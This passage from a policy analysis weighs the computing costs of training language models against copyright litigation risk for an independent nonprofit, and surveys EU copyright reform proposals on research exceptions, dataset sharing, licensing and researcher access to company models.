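Suppose each model in the two-model study has 7 billion parameters and trains on 1 trillion tokens, about twice as many as in *Deep Ignorance*. At six operations per parameter per token, each model needs:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.2 × 10²² operations

An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train AI, can perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the usual precision. A well-run training job achieves about 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. Training one model would take about 29,000 hours on one chip, or 19 days on 64 chips. Cloud companies have typically rented out these chips for $2 to $4 an hour. At $3 an hour, training costs about $87,500 per model, or $175,000 for the pair.

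The same calculation for larger models gives very different totals:

| Size of each model | Training tokens | Operations per model | Chip hours per model | Cost of two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters (the two-model study) | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10²² | 29,000 | $175,000 |
| 70 billion (the larger Apertus model) | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 million | $26 million |
| 405 billion (Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model) | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 26 million | $158 million |

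These figures are slightly optimistic. Meta reported using about 31 million chip hours for the model in the last row, and the table leaves out failed runs and pilot experiments.

The legal risk does not grow as fast as the computing bill. If a US court found that the corpus infringed copyright in 10,000 newspaper articles, the ordinary minimum statutory damages would be $7.5 million. That is 43 times the computing bill for the two-model study, but only about a twentieth of the bill for the largest pair in the table.

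If the models and the corpus grew in proportion, computing would start to cost more than this claim at about 46 billion parameters and 6.6 trillion tokens. If a larger corpus also contained more of the publisher's articles, damages would grow in proportion to the corpus, while computing costs would grow with the square of its size. The two would then be equal at about 300 billion parameters and 43 trillion tokens, at roughly $320 million each.

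The nonprofit would owe damages only if someone sued and won. If the chance of that were 2%, the expected loss would be $150,000, slightly less than the computing bill. But that average is a poor guide to the risk, because losing would bankrupt the nonprofit. Even a successful defence can cost more than $1 million if a US copyright case goes through trial.

A good research grant could therefore pay for the computing in the two-model study, but legal risk could still stop it. A nonprofit could not afford the same study with two frontier models under any copyright reform.

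At the smaller scale, salaries may cost more than computing power. Paying three people $150,000 each for a year would cost more than twice as much as the two training runs. Preparing text is also expensive. HPLT's €6 million budget for cleaning web text would pay to train roughly 40 pairs of 7-billion-parameter models.

### Free time on public supercomputers

Governments have made it easier for academics to get computing power. Since 2024, the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource has given researchers time on government and company machines. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, allocates time to research projects on machines in several member states. The UK's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 chips similar to the H100. If a job could use all of them efficiently, it would train both models in about 11 hours.

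Applicants must compete for this computing time, and a nonprofit outside a university may need an academic partner. An allocation doesn't pay for engineers who know how to train a model across hundreds of chips. Still, the Swiss team trained Apertus on a public supercomputer, so public computing can support much larger projects than the two-model study.

Free computing can limit which country's law a team works under. The nonprofit might prefer Japanese or Singaporean law, but if the computer it can use for free is in Bristol, UK law governs the copies it makes there.

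### Whether independents carry more of the risk

Companies are sued more often than nonprofits because they have more money and affect rightholders' markets more. But in October 2023 a group of authors that included the politician Mike Huckabee sued the nonprofit EleutherAI, along with Meta, Microsoft and Bloomberg, over Books3. The group later dropped its claims against EleutherAI.

Independent researchers are therefore probably less likely to be sued, but would suffer more if they lost. COMMUNIA's *Submission to the Call for Evidence* (2026) argues that legal uncertainty puts public-interest projects at a structural disadvantage because large companies can absorb the risk. Drabczyk and Tarkowski make a similar argument about "well-resourced global competitors".

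Neither source measures how much the risk burdens those competitors, but the interviews show the work it creates for some European projects. The German consortium SOOFI invested heavily in copyright policies and checks, sometimes checking individual data sources. The climate repository built a system that flags risky documents and records each legal decision.

Senftleben, Szkalej and Valk (2026), in *Towards a Digital Knowledge Act*, found similar caution outside AI. They conducted 17 interviews with experts from universities, libraries and other knowledge institutions in nine EU countries and the UK, and describe a culture of "defensive overcompliance". They did not interview AI companies for comparison. COMMUNIA funded the work, although the researchers say they had complete academic independence.

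The European projects also offer some evidence that money matters more. Drabczyk and Tarkowski report that OpenEuroLLM relies on existing web datasets largely because its budget does not cover crawling or licensing. One interviewee said that open models in smaller languages depend on public access to both data and computation.

The language-model projects in the study all went ahead despite the legal uncertainty, but they changed their legal basis, dropped datasets or spent more on checks. This suggests that copyright law more often changes a project than stops it. However, the study covered only teams that built models, so it leaves out any that gave up before they started.

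The third premise is plausible for training runs that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Nobody has measured how many projects the legal risk prevents, so the best support for the premise is the comparison between a possible judgment and a small organisation's budget. The conclusion needs qualifying, because a group that decides not to train can often download an open-weight model instead of asking a company for access.

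### Comparing countries

If copyright law were a major obstacle to text-mining research, countries with permissive rules should produce more of it. Christian Handke, Lucie Guibault and Joan-Josep Vallbé tested this with data on academic publications and found that data mining made up a significantly smaller share of research output in countries where researchers needed rightholders' express consent. Among those countries, mining research was less common where the rule of law was stronger, as one would expect if researchers there were more likely to obey the restriction.

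*Measuring the Impact of Copyright Balance* used an expert survey to build a database of how open, flexible and general countries' copyright exceptions have been over time. In tests on this database, more open exceptions were associated with more scholarly output. The funders included the Ford Foundation and Open Society Foundations, which the authors say did not influence the findings. PIJIP's *Empirical Research* (2023) describes later work at American University on mining exceptions, some of which also let researchers share their copies.

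These associations are weak evidence that exceptions cause more research. Rich countries with strong universities publish more under any law, and their researchers may be better at lobbying for exceptions. Counting publications about data mining misses projects that used it without mentioning it. Most research that mines text does not involve pretraining a language model, so an exception could help text mining research but make little difference to pretraining.

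The pattern is no clearer for models, although some examples fit the theory that permissive law helps. EleutherAI and the Allen Institute built fully open models in the United States, where they could argue fair use, and the Apertus team worked under Switzerland's research exception. In 2024 Japan's National Institute of Informatics released a 172-billion-parameter model and its training data.

Singapore's law is about as favourable to training as Japan's, but its national SEA-LION project has built recent models by further training weights that foreign companies released. China has no copyright exception specifically for text and data mining, yet Chinese companies produced Qwen and DeepSeek. Those models are open-weight rather than fully open, so their makers did not have to reveal their training data to rightholders. There are too few fully open models to separate the effect of copyright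 law from those of money, chips, skilled staff and language.

It is also hard to say how permissive a country's law is. *Copyright and Scientific Research in Europe* presents an index that scores ten exceptions in each EU member state, with higher scores for more conditions and legal uncertainty. According to COMMUNIA's *Barriers to Research* (2026), the index shows that every member state has implemented research exceptions more restrictively than EU law requires. But COMMUNIA also reports that Nobre (2026), in *The Post-DSM Copyright Report*, found that 20 of the 27 let researchers share copyrighted materials in some form. A country can allow sharing and still attach many conditions to its exceptions, so its ranking depends on which features the researcher counts.

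Some national differences are large enough to affect the two-model study. EARE says Slovakia's version of Article 3 covers cultural institutions and schools but leaves out research organisations. Poland's version excludes research done for direct or indirect financial gain. This may be partly why PLLuM, a Polish project that wanted businesses to use its model, chose Article 4. Protection against contract terms that forbid mining is also less uniform than one would expect from the directive. COMMUNIA reports that Nobre found no explicit protection in two member states for any of the three exceptions that Article 7(1) covers.

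Member states adopted the 2019 directive at different times, so a better study could compare text-mining publications before and after each country changed its law, using fields that rarely mine text as a control. Researchers would learn more about biomedical text mining than about pretraining, which only a few groups in each country attempt.

### The EU review and its economic study

In May 2026 the European Commission (2026) asked for evidence on its review of the 2019 directive and on a possible new law. The topics included generative AI and access to works for research, and contributions were due by 25 June. A more detailed questionnaire followed, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, which has a section on research. Initiative Urheberrecht, a German alliance of 44 creators' organisations, expects a proposal in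 the first quarter of 2027.

The Commission had already ordered an economic study of two possible reforms. One is a harmonised copyright exception for research. The other is a secondary publication right, which would let researchers post their papers in a public repository even if a publisher's contract forbids it. A consortium led by the consultancies Visionary Analytics and Technopolis Group carried out the study, which was published on 30 April 2026.

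ERA Portal Austria's *EC publishes new study on economic impact of possible measures* (2026) summarises a European Commission study, which concludes that more ambitious reforms tend to bring larger gains for researchers and larger risks for publishers. The study identifies no single best option and leaves legislators to weigh the trade-offs.

A study based on surveys, interviews and publication data estimated that research organisations spend about €4 billion a year on scholarly publishing and that 72% of European publications were open access in 2024, according to IP Helpdesk's *Economic Impact of Measures to Improve Access and Reuse of Scientific Knowledge* (2026).

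Publishers criticised the study before and after it appeared. In December 2025 several organisations signed *Critique of ongoing “Economic analysis of options”* (2025), which objected to the questionnaire's design and saw a "predisposition toward confirmation bias". After publication, STM, which represents scientific publishers, complained in *EU COM releases economic analysis of potential interventions* that the reform scenarios were "not properly substantiated". STM also points out that the study found no statistically significant effect of existing secondary publication rights on open access.

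That finding is a reason to doubt that a new right would quickly open many more papers. Wyber (2026), in *Ten Findings Policymakers Should Read Before Proposing Research Rights Reform*, takes a more favourable view of the study. He stresses that about half of European research publications are already in a repository. He also objects that the study doesn't assess whether the cost of publishers' role is fair. Wyber campaigns for the reforms and STM's members could lose income from them, so neither is a neutral reader.

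The study mainly covers scientific publishing, so it does not show how a research exception would affect newspapers or novelists. It is still relevant to a nonprofit that wants journal articles in its corpus. According to OpenAIRE's *From Access to Reuse* (2026), a mining exception governs what people may do with text they can already access, while a secondary publication right affects what text is available. A nonprofit without subscriptions might therefore gain more from the publication right than from a wider Article 3.

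### A wider research exception

COMMUNIA wants a mandatory research exception that works across borders and covers people outside institutions. It also wants the law to confirm that training a model counts as text and data mining, and that research organisations can publish weights and datasets under Article 3. ALLEA would also open the exception to citizen scientists and investigative journalists.

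The nonprofit would benefit most from confirmation that it can release its weights under an open licence. It could then rely on Article 3 without worrying that commercial use by others might undermine its research purpose. COMMUNIA describes its proposal on datasets as a clarification too, but publishing a corpus would require a new permission.

Some developers whom Drabczyk and Tarkowski interviewed would extend Article 3 to publicly funded AI projects that release their weights and code openly, whoever carries out the training. This would help a consortium such as SOOFI, but a nonprofit funded by private donations might gain nothing. EARE goes further and wants to remove the distinction between commercial and non-commercial research, because university projects often lead to products. Its proposal would also benefit the large technology companies that publishers worry about most.

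News Media Europe, which represents more than 2,700 news brands, opposes any broadening that would weaken the market for press licences or give commercial AI "a fresh route" around permission in its *Contribution to the Call for Evidence on a targeted initiative* (2026). It already considers the opt-out ineffective, partly because pirate sites republish paywalled articles and developers may train on those copies. It cites a Dutch study in which crawlers ignored robots.txt opt-outs entirely, although other measurements of compliance are mixed.

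The European Writers' Council rejects the starting point of the reform. Its *EWC Position Paper on the 5th Anniversary of the entry into force* (2026) maintains that the exceptions do not cover the production of language models at all, and regards memorised books as evidence of infringement. It describes the current reading of the exceptions as a free buffet for foreign technology companies, and says that half of fiction writers receive no advance for their books. These complaints are mainly about commercial developers, but a rule that training never counts as text and data mining would also stop the nonprofit.

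Scientific publishers have a more specific objection under the three-step test, which is that research is the normal exploitation of academic works (STM, 2024). A journal publisher's customers are researchers, whereas a novelist doesn't depend on sales to text miners. The objection would be strong against an exception that let researchers mine journals without a subscription. It is weaker against Article 3, which still requires lawful access, and weaker still for ordinary web pages.

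### Sharing datasets with other researchers

Creative Commons wants Article 3 to allow researchers to make their datasets public so that others can reproduce their results. This would let the nonprofit publish its corpus, but publishers would lose practical control over any paywalled articles in it.

Some of Drabczyk and Tarkowski's interviewees suggest a narrower right to share and securely host datasets across borders, but only for verification, peer review and tests for bias. This right would resemble the German rule but apply throughout the EU. The nonprofit could let another laboratory rerun its experiment without publishing the text. A right this narrow is easier to defend against the publishers' objection, but it would do little for researchers who want to use the corpus for unrelated projects.

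Rights to share data would also need to address subscription licences. LIBER, an association of research libraries, says that collaborators often cannot tell whether everyone in a project may use data that one university obtained under its licence. Senftleben and colleagues consider a country-of-origin rule, which could let a project follow the law of one member state instead of several.

### Protection for mistakes made in good faith

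COMMUNIA proposes that research organisations not owe damages if they reasonably believed their use was lawful or followed a recognised procedure for respecting rights. This protection would not cover intentional or reckless infringement. A new European advisory body could issue opinions, and courts would presume that an institution following them had acted in good faith unless someone proved otherwise.

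The proposal resembles the American rule for universities and libraries, but it would also protect independent nonprofits that qualify as research organisations. It would save them less money than the same rule would in the United States, because EU law generally bases damages on the rightholder's loss or the licence fee the user should have paid. European nonprofits therefore face no equivalent of the American $750 minimum per work.

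COMMUNIA's proposal would mainly help by giving cautious university lawyers a procedure to follow. It limits only damages, so the nonprofit might still have to stop using its models or pay legal costs. Rightholders would lose compensation for some honest mistakes.

### Public corpora and paid licences

Drabczyk and Tarkowski want Europe to build a public training corpus. COMMUNIA estimates that libraries already have at least 2 million digitised public domain books that they can't share for AI training because of agreements with the companies that digitised them. At 100,000 words each, these books would supply about 200 billion words. Releasing them would take nothing from living authors, but it would be little help to studies that need recent science or ordinary web pages. A public corpus with modern text would still need licences or a new exception.

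Publishers would rather sell licences. EARE cites reports that OpenAI agreed to pay the Wall Street Journal $250 million over five years and Axel Springer about $25–30 million over three years. Even one year of the Axel Springer deal would cost around 50 times as much as the computing for the two-model study. A nonprofit should have to pay each publisher less, because such deals can also cover showing news to a chatbot's users, but it would need text from thousands of publishers.

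News Media Europe supports voluntary collective licensing, including extended schemes, under which a collecting body can license works on behalf of owners who haven't joined it. If such a body offered a cheap research tariff, the nonprofit would avoid thousands of negotiations. But News Media Europe opposes making publishers take part, so the corpus could still lack titles whose publishers refused.

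COMMUNIA proposes a levy on commercial AI systems in the EU trained on publicly available information. The money would support libraries, scientific repositories and public-interest AI infrastructure. It could help pay for the nonprofit's text and computing, but it would not directly compensate the writers whose books companies have used. EARE suggests supporting the creative sector from the EU budget instead, so taxpayers rather than AI companies would pay.

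Some of the publishers' other demands would also affect independent developers. News Media Europe wants an itemised list of protected works used to train generative models, and a presumption that a developer used a work if there are credible signs that it did. A team that publishes its corpus could easily meet both demands, but one that cannot would need detailed records, and a small team might struggle to disprove a claim. News Media Europe also wants the disclosure rules to apply to any model available on the EU market, wherever it was trained, which would reduce the advantage of training in Singapore or Japan.

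### A legal right of access to companies' models

Legislators could also require AI companies to open their models to researchers, which would reduce the need for independent training. The EU has a precedent in the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to give vetted researchers access to data for studying certain risks. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models, but it gives researchers no general right of access. The Commission's notice of its copyright review covers access to works, so a right of access to models would probably need a different law.

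Statutory access would be a better remedy for research on frontier models than changing Article 3, because no change to Article 3 could make those models affordable to build. Researchers could study the most capable systems without depending on a company's goodwill. The law could also require companies to provide intermediate checkpoints or let researchers search the training corpus on the company's own machines. Publishers also want to know what is in those corpora, so they share researchers' interest in disclosure.

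But researchers with access to a finished model still could not tell how it would have turned out if its corpus had been different. Repeating the training run for a model the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 would cost about $79 million, and no legislature is likely to make a company do that for an outside researcher. A law might instead require the company to train models of about 7 billion parameters on different versions of its corpus. The company would then choose the staff and run the code unless the law gave those tasks to someone independent. A university or nonprofit could run experiments of that size itself with a research grant, if it could lawfully obtain the text.
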